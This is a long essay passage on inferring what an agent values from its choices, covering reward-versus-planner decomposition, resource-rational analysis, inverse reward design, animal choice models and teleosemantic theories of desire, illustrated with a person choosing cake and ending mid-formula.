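On the standard story, Ana's ancestors lived where sugar was scarce and hunger was common. They couldn't count calories or foresee how a meal would affect the number of their grandchildren. For such learners, the best reward function would probably include a reward for sweetness itself. Ana has inherited that reward, and she now encounters cake every evening. This account explains why so many people struggle with cake and so few with celery, which Ana's behaviour alone does not explain.

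The simplest version of the story is wrong, or at least too simple. It holds that obesity is common in rich countries because humans have an unregulated appetite for sweet and fatty food, which selection never had reason to restrain. Nettle and Scott-Phillips give two objections. Physiologists have known for decades about mechanisms that regulate how much sugar people consume, and obesity in the West mainly affects the poor, especially poor women, whereas people who can afford whatever they like are much more likely to be slim. Nettle and Scott-Phillips prefer an account in which food choice and metabolism respond to how plentiful and predictable food is. On the first account, Ana's craving is a mismatch. On the second, if her income is irregular and she can't count on her meals, the craving might be an evolved mechanism responding to uncertainty as it was selected to. An observer would have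 to know which account is true of her before calling the craving a malfunction.

Suppose biologists settle all of this and can even measure how strongly the evolved taste affects her. Suppose also that, with β = 1, the taste adds 3 to her log-odds of choosing cake and everything else subtracts 0.80. The total is 2.20, which matches what she does. If the taste is one of her values, then ΔR = 3 − 0.80 = 2.20, the pull b is zero and she prefers cake. If the taste is a malfunction, it belongs to the planner, so b = 3, ΔR = −0.80 and she prefers fruit.

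One intermediate answer is to count as a value only the part of the taste that selection would favour in a world of cheap sugar. If that came to 1 of the 3 units, b would be 2 and she would prefer cake by 0.20. The evolutionary history and the measured strength of the taste are the same in each case, so a friend who accepted all the biology would still not know whether to bring cake.

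## The view that minds and tools can be read as good designs under limits

Ana's friend could ask how she makes decisions instead of where her tastes came from. Many psychologists and computer scientists treat a mind as a good design under limits, assuming that it does its job about as well as its environment and its available time, attention and memory allow. This is an assumption about the planner p. If an observer knows how a well-designed planner with Ana's limits would behave, whatever remains unexplained in her choices should come from her reward function R. Engineers reason similarly when they work out what an unfamiliar tool is for by asking which task it would do well.

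### Resource-rational analysis

For minds, the best-developed version of this idea is resource-rational analysis, which the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020 as a repeated cycle:

1. Describe the task that some part of the mind performs, and what a perfect solution would be.
2. Propose a set of procedures the brain could plausibly run, with the cost of each in time or memory and the benefit of greater accuracy.
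3. Work out which procedure strikes the best balance between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare that procedure's behaviour with what people actually do.
5. If the two differ, revise the description of the task or of the limits, and start again.

Rational analysis, an older method, worked in much the same way as resource-rational analysis but did not account for limits on computation. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes rational analysis as giving "teleological explanations", which account for a mental operation by the goal it serves. That makes resource-rational analysis a functional approach, although it judges an operation by how well it performs a task and does not require it to have a particular history.

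Anchoring on irrelevant numbers shows how the third step works. In 2018 Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues proposed that people start from the number they have just heard and adjust it bit by bit, stopping when further adjustment is no longer worth the effort. Take a simplified version with invented numbers. A bottle of wine is worth €30 to a buyer, though she has to think to arrive at that figure. Each step of thought halves the distance between her current guess and 30, and costs her effort worth €4. Each euro of error costs her €1. If her first guess is off by d, her total cost after t steps is

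d/2^t + 4t.

If she has just heard the number 80, she starts €50 too high. Her first three steps remove €25, €12.50 and €6.25 of error, so each is worth the €4 of effort it takes. A fourth would remove only about €3.10, so she stops and offers €36.25. If she has just heard the number 10, she starts €20 too low, takes two steps and offers €25. Her offers for the same wine differ by more than €11, even though she made the best use of her effort both times.

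An observer who assumed noisy rationality would conclude that the wine was worth more to her after she heard a high number. An observer who knew that each step halves the gap could recover the €30 from the two offers, because only one pair of whole-number step counts makes both offers fit a single value. But this works only if she adjusts towards what the wine is worth to her, and she could instead be adjusting towards her guess at the shop price.

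### Inferring preferences through limits

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend using resource rationality to allow for bias, because it generates hypotheses about biases nobody has listed. For example, it can explain habits as a way to avoid laborious planning when time is short. They object to giving the observer a list of known biases, because the list would depend on what psychologists happen to have discovered, and a missing bias would distort the inference. To apply resource rationality, a programmer builds in expectations about how long people think and how complicated their mental representations are, and the program then searches for goals that would make sense of their choices. It gives more weight to choices that people made after longer deliberation.

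Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this assumption may avoid the problem of compatible pairs, and it partly does. An agent that reliably pursues the opposite of what it wants uses its resources badly, so the assumption excludes the anti-greedy pair. But it still allows the greedy pair, in which Ana is rewarded just for doing what she does. That planner needs almost no computation and never makes a mistake, so it is an excellent design. To exclude it, the observer needs a further restriction on R. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose treating utility functions that are too hard to compute as less plausible, but a reward for doing what one does is no harder to compute than the policy.

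Recent work makes more progress by specifying the form of the planner in advance. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a robot infers what a human demonstrator intends by working backwards through a planner with limited rationality. The goal is a short program that can include subgoals and rules about the order of actions. *More Than Irrational* (2025) offers a general model of agents with limited memory, whereas many earlier models assumed perfect memory. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) infers the hidden settings of a person's planning, rather than her goals, and looks for the test environments that reveal most about those settings.

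Estimating goals and limits together is harder. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2020 method that recovers both an agent's rewards and how hard it is for the agent to acquire information. The method assumes the agent makes the best possible trade-off between the two, so its results can't be evidence that the agent does.

It is also unclear whether a mental cost counts as one of an agent's values or one of its limits. Resource-rational models usually include the cost of thinking in the agent's utility function. If Ana takes cake because deciding is tiresome, the model could count her dislike of deciding among the things she cares about. Armstrong and Mindermann's framework would more naturally put it in the planner, with her other forms of laziness. The arithmetic is the same either way, but a friend who wanted to help would make the decision for her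 if the dislike is one of her values, and might leave her alone if it belongs to the planner.

### Does the planner bring evolution's goals with it?

Armstrong and Mindermann considered this approach in 2017. They accepted that in theory many biases might be the best use of limited computation in some "ancestral" range of environments, and that an observer would then know which planners to expect. But they judged the problem extremely difficult in practice. They also objected that the approach assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's goals, "which is certainly not the case".

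The wine example shows part of the practical difficulty. Its conclusion depends on how fast the buyer adjusts, how much she minds the effort and how bad an error is for her, and all three numbers were invented. An analyst free to choose them could make almost any offer between 30 and 80 look optimal. The limits therefore need to be measured independently, perhaps from how long the same person takes over other tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether anyone can measure anchoring in a single individual at all, as opposed to a sample, and the wine example concerns only one person, Ana.

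Their objection about goals is weaker if the observer uses evolution to infer only the planner and leaves R open. Some limits are the same whatever a person wants. Someone who hopes for many grandchildren and someone who hopes to write a great poem can each keep only a few things in mind at once. An observer can use such limits without assuming that either person is trying to maximise fitness.

Other features of a planner depend on what is at stake. The wine buyer stopped after three steps because a euro of error cost her €1. If selection had fixed her stopping rule according to what such errors cost her ancestors in fitness, the rule would suit the goals of selection and might serve hers badly. The same problem affects biases more generally. Since selection acts on behaviour, it could have produced Ana's odds with a preference for cake and no pull, or with a preference for fruit and a pull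 of 3. Nothing in this process guarantees that the planner is good at getting Ana what she wants. (Singh and colleagues' optimal reward model has the same structure in reverse, since it holds the learner fixed and adjusts the reward.)

So the objection still applies in a modified form. The observer doesn't have to assume that Ana shares evolution's goals, but does have to assume that her planner is well designed for *her* goals. Selection supports only the claim that her planner and her goals together worked well for her ancestors. Learning might provide some of the missing support. If people come to think harder wherever their own mistakes hurt them, their effort will depend on how much is at stake for them. An experimenter could check this by paying more for accurate answers and seeing whether anchoring shrinks, although the test would assume that the participants want the money.

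### Good design without consistency

A further difficulty is that "rational" means different things in different fields. Alex Kacelnik, a zoologist at Oxford, distinguishes three meanings. Philosophers and psychologists tend to call an action rational if the agent reached it by good reasoning. Economists call an agent's choices rational if they are consistent, as they would be if she were maximising a single quantity. Biologists call behaviour rational if it maximises fitness in the circumstances the animal normally meets.

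Methods for inferring preferences mostly rely on the economists' meaning of rationality. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* describes its principles as necessary conditions for a scale of value that stays the same across contexts. A reward function is such a scale. Arguments from good design support only rationality in the biologists' sense. According to a result by Kacelnik and two colleagues, discussed in Berg and Gigerenzer's *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, an animal can be rational in either sense without being rational in the other. An animal may sensibly try a poorer source of food now and then to check whether conditions have changed, which makes its choices look inconsistent. An animal that always preferred pebbles to seeds would be consistent but would starve.

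Selection can even favour inconsistent-looking choices directly. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, model an animal that maximises its long-run rate of energy gain from foods that come and go. Suppose that it can meet three foods and handle only one at a time:

| Food | Energy | Handling time | Average time before it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
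| A | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 1,000 |
| C | 18 | 10 | 2 |

A food that has disappeared takes about 1,000 units of time to come back. Eating one helping of B doesn't use it up. The best choice from each pair is then as follows:

- From A and B, the animal should take B. In the 20 units of time that A requires, it could eat B four times and gain 32.
- From B and C, it should take C. In 10 units of time it could gain 16 from B, and C gives it 18.
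- From A and C, it should take A. Whichever it leaves will be gone by the time it finishes, and B isn't there to fill the time saved by choosing C. Time is therefore cheap, and 20 beats 18.

The animal prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. Its choices violate transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers C to B and B to A should also prefer C to A. They also violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that removing an unchosen option should not change the choice. The animal takes C when all three foods are present, but switches to A if B is removed.

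No reward function that gives each food a fixed number can produce this cycle. A program that assumed noisy rationality and saw each pair equally often would rate the three foods as equally good and classify the animal's choices as random, even though they are systematic and have a single aim. People can face choices with the same structure. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives the example of a small developer who renovates one house at a time, and whose best choice between two houses can depend on a third.

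The economist Herbert Gintis found none of this surprising. In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), he objects that the animal has more than three options, because the chances that each food will appear or disappear are part of what it is choosing. He is right that the cycle vanishes once "A while B is around" and "A while B is gone" count as different options. But an observer then has to decide which differences in circumstances to count, and if they all count, any behaviour is consistent. A functional fact helps here, since someone who knows that foraging is for gaining energy can tell that the presence of B matters and the colour of the sky probably doesn't.

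An experiment with starlings gives the approach some support. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, offered the birds two options with uncertain, delayed food. One gave a lower chance of food but signalled straight away whether food was coming. The birds strongly preferred it, and so lost food, even though they could not use the information. When the signal came only just before the outcome, this strong preference disappeared. Vasconcelos and colleagues show that the same preferences would bring in the most food if the birds could act on what they learned, as a predator does when it abandons a hopeless chase. On that reading, the starlings want food and follow a rule that suits the wild better than the laboratory, although their choices alone might suggest that they care more about information than about food. Houston, McNamara and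 Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, make the general point that a bad decision can be a side effect of a rule that performs well overall.

Good design and consistency often go together. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (2017), Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues found that male flies ranked females from different genetic lines in a transitive order, and that these choices gave them more offspring. Peter Trimmer, who helped build the foraging model, told Nature News that error is a very simple explanation for much behaviour that looks irrational. An observer who sees Ana choose inconsistently therefore can't tell from that alone whether she is making mistakes.

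She might also lack a complete set of preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people evaluate their options in several separate ways, then try to weigh these evaluations against each other before deciding. The weighing sometimes fails. For example, cake may be better for pleasure and fruit for health, with no fact about which is better overall. In that case ΔR doesn't exist, and a method that returns a number for it is wrong however well it models her limits.

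### Objectives that designers write down

Made things seem easier, because a designer often writes down what a machine is supposed to achieve. But the written objective can be wrong too. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, which treats a stated objective as evidence of what the designer wanted. Write R̃ for the stated objective, R for what the designer wanted, and M for the environment she had in mind when she wrote it. Then

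P(R | R̃, M) ∝ P(R̃ | R, M) × P(R).

The last term is how plausible R was beforehand. The term before it is the chance that a designer who wanted R would write R̃. The method makes this chance proportional to exp(β × V), where V is how well the machine would behave in M, judged by R, if it pursued R̃. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this as an extension of noisy rationality from actions to stated reward functions.

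Suppose that a canteen manager programs a serving robot to score 1 point per portion of fruit and 0 for everything else. In the kitchen where she tested it, the robot could serve each customer either one portion of fruit or one slice of cake. Consider three things she might have wanted, all equally plausible beforehand:

- fruit, at 1 per portion;
- fruit, at 1 per portion, but with a loss of 10 for serving nuts;
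- cake, at 1 per slice.

Suppose β = 2 and the only other objective she could have written rewards cake. The chance that she would write the fruit objective is e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88 if she wanted fruit, with or without the concern about nuts, and about 0.12 if she wanted cake. The two fruit hypotheses therefore have probability 0.47 each, and cake has 0.06. The test kitchen had no nuts, so the objective she wrote is no evidence of whether she is concerned about them.

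In a new kitchen that also offers a mix of nuts and two portions of fruit, a robot that followed the objective literally would serve the mix, which scores 2. Averaged over the three hypotheses, the mix is worth about −2.8 and plain fruit about 0.94, so a robot using inverse reward design serves plain fruit. It treats the objective as a good solution for the kitchen it was written for, much as Vasconcelos and colleagues treat the starlings' rule as a good solution for the wild. The calculation still needs a value of β for the manager, which is an assumption about her planner.

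Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system with a broad job should meet the standards that suit its social role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than the wishes of one designer or user. They want the people the system affects to negotiate those standards. They think matching people's preferences is a poor aim for such a system because preferences change, conflict between contexts and may be incomplete. They would judge a system with a narrow task by criteria specific to that task.

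This account of what a tool ought to do does fairly well on the authority test, since the standard comes from an agreement among the people with a stake in the tool. It is less useful for working out what anyone values. A robot that meets every standard for a good assistant still has to find out whether Ana would like cake, and no comparable agreement settles what Ana is for.

### Which limit would give Ana a pull of 3?

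Suppose that cake is worth 2.20 more to Ana than fruit on taste alone, but that the harm to her health lowers its value by 3. Then ΔR = 2.20 − 3 = −0.80, and she prefers fruit. If she decides on taste alone, with β = 1, her log-odds of choosing cake are 2.20 and she takes it 9 times in 10. The pull of 3 is then the harm she leaves out, and the remaining question is which limit would make her leave it out.

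She might plan only as far as the end of the meal. She might also treat each evening as a separate decision, which economists call narrow bracketing. A single slice does no noticeable harm, so she would notice the harm only by considering many evenings together, but there are over a billion ways to choose between two desserts for 30 evenings. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) reports a 2022 result by Camara that gives a computational reason for narrow bracketing, which is that large combined choices become manageable when they split into separate parts. Attention is a third possible explanation, since a cake on the table may fill her mind with its taste. Some researchers already try to estimate attentional biases of this kind from behaviour.

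Habit saves effort, but it is a doubtful explanation of Ana's choices. If she considered her health, she would take cake about 31 times in 100 instead of 90. Each cake leaves her 0.80 worse off than fruit would, so thinking would gain her about 0.47 an evening. Not thinking is the better use of her resources only if the effort of thinking outweighs that gain. A single decision that settled the next 30 desserts would gain her about 14, so it would have to be extremely tiring to be not worth making. Limits on computation explain hurried or unfamiliar choices more easily than a choice someone has made every night for years.

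They also don't explain why someone who has thought it all through, and knows she would rather have fruit, takes the cake. She may be giving too little weight to the distant future, but that isn't a shortage of computation. Fawcett and colleagues, who study how natural selection shapes choices between delayed rewards, note that laboratory animals use rules shaped in their ancestral environment and need not behave optimally in the laboratory. A rule like that might account for Ana's neglect of her health. But caring less about the future could also be one of her values, in which case it belongs in R.

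Even if the friend could establish that Ana plans only to the end of the meal, this would not show that she prefers fruit. Her choices would then contain no information about how much her health matters to her. Call this amount L. The friend would know only that ΔR = 2.20 − L, which is positive if she cares a little about her health and negative if she cares a lot. The evenings when the cake was in the drawer suggest that L is 3, if walking to the drawer gave her time to think about her health and changed nothing else. To find L, the friend needs choices in which Ana took her health into account, and a way of knowing that she did.

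## The view that function tells us which parts of a mind are its desires

To find out whether Ana had her health in mind, her friend would need to know how she chose as well as what she chose. Two agents with the same policy can run different algorithms, and some part of an agent's algorithm may be its desire. Several philosophers think we can use facts about function to tell which part is the desire and what it is a desire for.

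### One poker hand, two algorithms

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the idea with a game of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards on the table include another king and two tens, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing as though he does. Alice can fold, which gives up the hand, but she chooses to call, which matches his bet and makes them both show their cards.

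Perhaps Alice wants money. Or perhaps she wants Bob, and hopes to flatter him by letting him win a large sum. In this hand, one reward function is exactly the negative of the other. Armstrong and Mindermann write an algorithm for each:

- The money algorithm estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards, and calls if the chance is above 0.5.
- The love algorithm estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour, and calls if the chance is below 0.5.

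Both algorithms call here, since Alice's cards are strong and Bob looks confident. Someone who could read the code would know what she wanted. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the code would reveal this only if the variables mean what their names suggest.

Suppose we delete the names from the money algorithm, leaving only a number x, calculated from some inputs, and a rule to call when x is above 0.5. Alice wants money if x is her chance of winning, but she wants Bob to win if x is her chance of losing. x could be her chance of losing even though it goes up when her cards are good, because she might have misunderstood the rules of poker. It would then be a terrible estimate of her chance of losing, rather than a good estimate of her chance of winning. This is the reversed pair again, now inside the algorithm, and to exclude it an observer has to know what x is *supposed* to track.

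An observer can have three levels of access to an agent. With black-box access, she can put the agent in any situation and see what it does, which reveals its policy. With white-box access, she can also follow the agent's algorithm step by step, but every name in it is a random string. She can see that module A sends a number to module B, but not what either module does for the agent. What Armstrong calls structured white-box access adds the labels, so she also knows which module holds beliefs, which holds preferences and which selects actions.

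Each step up requires further assumptions, because many algorithms share a policy and many sets of labels fit the same algorithm. If two modules both receive observations and send their results to a third, which picks the action, an observer could call the first "beliefs" and the second "preferences", or the reverse. She could also redraw the boundaries so that the first two only pass information along and the third contains everything else, which amounts to the indifferent planner. Further requirements would exclude some of these options. For example, preferences should probably change more slowly than beliefs. But somebody has to supply each requirement, and a general theory of what makes something a desire would be better than a growing list.

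### What a desire is for

Teleosemantics is the theory that a mental state's content (what it is about) depends on the function of the state or of the mechanisms that make and use it. Philosophers developed it largely to explain how a mental state can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. If a mental state represented whatever caused it, this one would mean "cat or crumpled paper", and the person would have made no mistake. Teleosemantics offers a solution to this "disjunction problem", because a state whose function is to indicate cats can fail to do so, just as a heart can fail to pump.

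Theories of desire face a similar problem about effects. Ana's desire leads to a sweet taste, a dirty plate and perhaps some extra weight, and a theory has to pick out the effect she wanted. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation* (1993), the philosopher David Papineau proposes that a desire is for the effect it has the biological purpose of producing, meaning the effect for which past selection favoured that desire or the ability to form it. Papineau counts learning as a kind of selection that happens within one lifetime, as when a pigeon presses a bar more often because pressing it has brought food.

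He then defines the content of beliefs through the desires they serve. A belief is true in the conditions under which acting on it would satisfy the desires it works with. Papineau rejects the simpler option of dropping the biology and defining beliefs and desires through each other, using only the principle that true beliefs lead to satisfied desires. He says this is like trying to solve "a single equation with two unknowns". If Ana reaches for the cake, she might want cake and believe that it is cake, or want fruit and believe that it is fruit. Both explanations fit the principle, because in each case she gets what she wants if her belief is true. Planners and reward functions pose the same problem, and Papineau solves it by first using a desire's history to determine what the desire is for.

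Alice's rule of calling when x is high also has a history, and the same code could have different purposes depending on why she kept it. If she kept it because it won her money, its purpose is to win money, and x is supposed to track winning hands, even if it tracks them badly tonight. If she kept it because Bob became friendlier each time she lost, x is supposed to track losing hands.

Papineau's theory does well on the narrowing test in one important respect, because it can exclude the reversed pair. On this theory, a state that persisted because it led its owners to eat sweet things can't be a desire to avoid them. Singh and colleagues' model of evolved rewards could exclude the reversed pair only because the experimenters already knew that the creature sought reward. In Papineau's case, the bridge assumption is the theory of content itself. The theory also does fairly well on the independence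 test, because a biologist can study what kept a mechanism in existence without knowing what its owner values.

Papineau needs desires to be real inner states, since selection can't act on something that exists only in an onlooker's description. He argues that people must have short-term goals, and not just the aim of passing on their genes, because they go on eating chocolate after they learn that it only makes them fat. They must also have beliefs about how to reach those goals, because they can work out that a new confectionery shop sells chocolate. Insects with fixed routines could not do this.

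Selection may sometimes work around these goals. It may have disposed people to believe before a battle that they won't be hurt, even when they probably will, so that they don't flinch. This looks like a counterexample, because the belief seems to serve its purpose by being false. Papineau answers that preventing flinching is a special purpose, separate from a belief's normal purpose of helping people get what they want. A coward who wants above all to stay unhurt doesn't get what he wants if this belief leads him into battle. Similarly, if evolution had disposed Ana to think that one more slice never hurts, an observer who followed Papineau would count this as an error in her beliefs, not as evidence that she doesn't care about her health.

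### Four ways to label a component

Ruth Millikan, whose 1984 book is one of the founding works of teleosemantics, bases her theory on what she calls proper functions. On her rough definition, these are the same as selected-effect functions for organs and instinctive behaviours. Millikan (1995) explains misrepresentation as malfunction in this sense. To find out what a representation means, she looks at its consumers, the systems that use it. On her account, a desire's content is the result it is supposed to guide its consumers to produce.

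In *Teleosemantics* (2016), Papineau uses a monkey's call to explain the idea of a consumer. The monkey that calls is the producer, and the monkeys that respond are the consumers. What the call means depends on when their response would help them. For instance, if they respond by running up a tree, and this helps only when a leopard is near, the call means that a leopard is near.

In Karen Neander's informational version of teleosemantics, a perceptual state represents what the system that produces it has the function of responding to. She developed this theory mainly for perception, so an observer can use it to determine what a detector detects, but would need to extend it to identify which states are desires.

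In 2004, Timothy Schroeder proposed a theory of desire based on the brain's reward system, which learns by strengthening whatever led to a better result than expected. He argues that wanting something for its own sake consists in the representation of that thing driving this system, so that the brain treats the thing as a reward. Wanting usually leads to action and pleasure, but he doesn't think it consists in either. Someone can want their team to win, for example, without being able to do anything about it.

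Suppose a scan of Ana's brain finds a component that becomes active when sugar touches her tongue. Its activity makes her take another bite and makes her more likely to choose the same dessert tomorrow. Papineau and Millikan would ask which of the component's past effects explain why it exists. If it exists because it guided behaviour towards some result, they would call it a desire for that result. Neander would ask what it has the function of responding to, and would probably call it a representation of sweetness. Schroeder would call it a desire because it drives reward learning, but he would need a theory of representation, perhaps one of the other three, to say what the desire is for.

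These labels can change the inferred preference. Evolutionary history did not settle whether the 3 that Ana's taste for sugar adds to her log-odds belongs to her reward function, R, or to her planner. If the component responsible is a desire, the 3 belongs to R, and she prefers cake. If the component is a habit that moves her hand when she sees a plate, without representing any result, the 3 belongs to the planner, and she prefers fruit.

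An experimenter might be able to tell whether Ana chooses cake out of habit. Psychologists test for habits in rats by making a food unpleasant and seeing whether the rats keep working for it. If someone secretly made Ana's cake tasteless and she kept choosing it for weeks, her choice would look more like a habit. This test would give better evidence than her ordinary choices could, but it still relies on the rule that desires belong in the reward function, which is questionable for a desire she wishes she didn't have.

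### The frog's detector

The main objection to teleosemantics is that functions are not specific enough to fix content, and its standard example is a frog. When something small and dark moves past, cells in the frog's visual system become active and the frog shoots out its tongue. In the ponds where frogs evolved, the things that set off these cells were usually flies, and flies are food. The cells might therefore represent a small dark moving thing, a fly or food. Each of these contents gives a different answer about when the frog has made a mistake:

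| What moves past the frog | If the content is "small dark moving thing" | If it is "fly" | If it is "food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| An edible beetle | Correct | Mistaken | Correct |
| A poisonous fly | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |
| A lead pellet | Correct | Mistaken | Mistaken |

Jerry Fodor pressed this objection in 1990. Natural selection favoured frogs whose tongues went out when a fly passed. When these frogs caught flies, they were also catching small dark moving things and catching food. Selection works through what happens to actual animals, so if being a fly, being a small dark moving thing and being food nearly always occurred together, no difference in survival could have depended on which of these the detector was for.

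Asking what would have happened if flies had been different doesn't settle whether the state of the frog's detector represents food or small dark things. If flies hadn't been nourishing, selection wouldn't have favoured the detector, which suggests that it is for detecting food. But the detector also wouldn't have helped the frog catch flies if they had been large and pale, which suggests that it is for detecting small dark things.

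A similar problem arises with some marine bacteria that can't tolerate much oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them respond to the Earth's magnetic field and steer them down towards sediment with little oxygen. An experimenter with a bar magnet can lead them upwards to their death. Fred Dretske, another founder of teleosemantics, hoped that this was a clear case of a natural mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he then saw that whether it is a mistake depends on the magnets' function. The magnets have misled the bacteria if their function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

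Dretske suggested in 1986 that if a creature can always learn new ways of detecting the same thing, its inner state represents that thing, because there is no fixed list of cues that the state could represent instead. This would help with Ana, who can recognise cake by its look, its smell or the box it came in. But Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so the list of cues that any creature ever learns is finite. Dretske might reply that the cues it *could* have learned count too, though Loewer doubted that this would work. Requiring this kind of learning for content also seems to imply that innate perception can't be mistaken, and Dretske later dropped the requirement.

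### The consumer and the producer

Millikan replies to the frog problem by looking at what the detector's consumers need, which in this case are the tongue and the digestive system. They have kept frogs alive only when the thing they caught was food. Its being small and dark did not nourish the frog. The detector's state therefore means something like "food here", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

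This fits the idea that representations exist because they are useful, but it allows mistakes where nothing seems to have broken down, as when a frog with a healthy visual system snaps at a pellet. Neander therefore asks what the detector itself was selected to respond to. The eye can't respond to nutrition, but it can respond to size, contrast and movement, and scientists who study frog and toad vision explain it in terms of these features. On her theory, the detector's state represents a small, dark, moving thing, so a frog that snaps at pellets represents them correctly. A frog with damaged cells that snapped at large pale rocks would be misrepresenting them.

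Each reply has a problem. In Neander's theory, a frog could starve in a tank full of pellets without ever misrepresenting anything. In Millikan's, it is hard to stop adding conditions to what the frog's state means. The frog also needs its food to be free of poison and needs there to be no heron behind it, yet nobody wants to say that the state means "safe, non-toxic food with no heron nearby". Millikan can answer that most of these conditions are background and don't vary with the state, but then she needs a principle for separating content from background.

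Millikan also argues that no system can have the function of producing states that correlate with the world. Her own visual system can't have the function of ensuring that other people's visual systems signal red only when something is red. On her view, working visual systems do carry information, but only as a side effect, like the thump of a heart. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a theory based on causes instead of correlations might avoid this objection. That seems right, because what causes a state in one frog doesn't depend on what happens in other frogs.

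*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* cites more than a dozen philosophers who have tried to solve the frog problem, and reports a consensus that none of them succeeded. It names Millikan's reply as one of the two best. The philosopher Frances Egan is more pessimistic, writing in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* that neither the informational nor the teleological theories available pick out content as fine-grained and determinate as mental representations are supposed to have.

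Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, accepts that it is often unclear what selection has selected for, but describes the unclarity as "local, not holistic". She expects most purposes to be definite within fairly narrow limits. The frog example supports her, since Fodor's candidates are "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing", and nobody proposes "absence of flies". This uncertainty is small compared with that left by a theorem that allows every reward function. Whether it matters depends on what the observer wants to do. An observer can ignore it when feeding the frog live flies, but not when choosing between pellets and poisonous flies.

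### Swampman and the organised user

If content depends on history, two physically identical creatures can differ in what they want. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally assembling a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe the problem that this duplicate, Swampman, creates for the classical theories. His inner states have the same causal organisation as anyone else's, but nothing selected them for anything, so on these theories they have no function and hence no content.

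A swamp duplicate of Ana would take cake 9 times in 10, sigh afterwards and claim to be watching her weight. On the classical theory, she wouldn't want cake or anything else. A friend with a complete map of her brain couldn't discover this, since her brain is the same as Ana's. Structured white-box access would therefore require more than looking inside an agent, because the labels depend on events that may have left no trace there.

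Defenders of the theory often say that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about such a strange case. Dretske imagined a whirlwind assembling an exact copy of his Toyota. The copy has a needle where the fuel gauge should be, but the needle doesn't have the function of indicating fuel, so it can't be wrong about how much is in the tank. That seems plausible for the car but is less convincing for swamp-Ana, who would protest if somebody took her dinner away. Few people would ask about her ancestry before deciding whether she minded. This is a problem for the authority test, since history may explain why a creature has a desire without explaining why the desire matters to the creature.

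Other versions of the theory need less history. On Nicholas Shea's theory, as Landau and Keren explain, Swampman has no definite content at first but gains it as he learns from success and failure. Swamp-Ana might then want cake after a few desserts. *Teleosemantics without Etiology* goes further by replacing the historical notion of function with a modal one, which depends on what a trait would do in other circumstances. On the organisational account, Swamp-Ana's appetite has a function from the moment she appears, because it helps to keep her alive. Each of these changes makes the verdict on her more believable, but each would also require an observer to look at different facts when labelling the real Ana.

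Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, raises a different objection, that teleosemantics can't explain how the first representations arose. The theory applies only to states that some other part of the system already uses to guide behaviour. Wu accepts that natural selection involves no representation, but argues that a state must have this "organised downstream use" before selection can give it content, and that a system organised in this way already uses representations. Wu allows that teleosemantics may still explain what a state means in a creature that already represents things, which is what its founders meant it to do.

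For someone studying Ana, the origin of representation doesn't matter much, because she plainly has representations already. But a practical version of the worry remains, because an observer using Millikan's method must divide the agent into producers and consumers before working out what the consumer needs. An unlabelled white box doesn't settle that division. A frog's anatomy suggests one, since the eye, the tongue and the stomach are separate organs. In a human brain, the system that uses a craving may be intertwined with the system that produces it, and different ways of separating them could give the craving different contents.

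### Trained networks

Philosophers have extended teleosemantics to artificial neural networks, with training in place of natural selection. Training repeatedly adjusts the connections in a network and keeps the adjustments that improve its score, so a state inside the network can have the function of doing whatever led training to keep it. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a program that produces credit scores. With different training data, the same initial program could have identified people's political affiliation or their favourite films instead, so its original code doesn't determine what its outputs mean.

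Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models have the kind of causal history that gives their internal states meaning, particularly models fine-tuned on people's ratings of their answers. They don't claim that such models understand anything. Landau and Keren, drawing on a 2026 result by Gröger and colleagues, warn that larger networks have more accidental correlations between their internal activity and features of the world, so an observer who labelled components by correlation alone would find more false matches in them. They recommend studying what other parts of the network do with a state, much as Millikan looks at consumers. Unlike with frogs, researchers can record a network's whole training history and test whether it singles out one goal.

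### Sweetness, energy or this cake?

The frog problem also arises for the effects of Ana's desire. The desire leads her to eat sweet things. Eating them gave her ancestors energy, the energy kept them alive, and staying alive let them have children. Selection favoured the desire because of all these effects, since each mattered because of the next. Papineau stops the chain at short-term goals because human brains don't aim directly at passing on genes. This rules out children as what the desire is for, but it doesn't obviously settle whether the desire is for sweetness or energy.

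Neander's approach favours sweetness, because that is what the tongue responds to. Millikan's approach favours energy, because the body that used the signal needed fuel and gained nothing from the taste itself. Schroeder's approach depends on which representation drives Ana's reward learning. In the standard computational model, the learning signal is

δ = r + V(next situation) − V(present situation),

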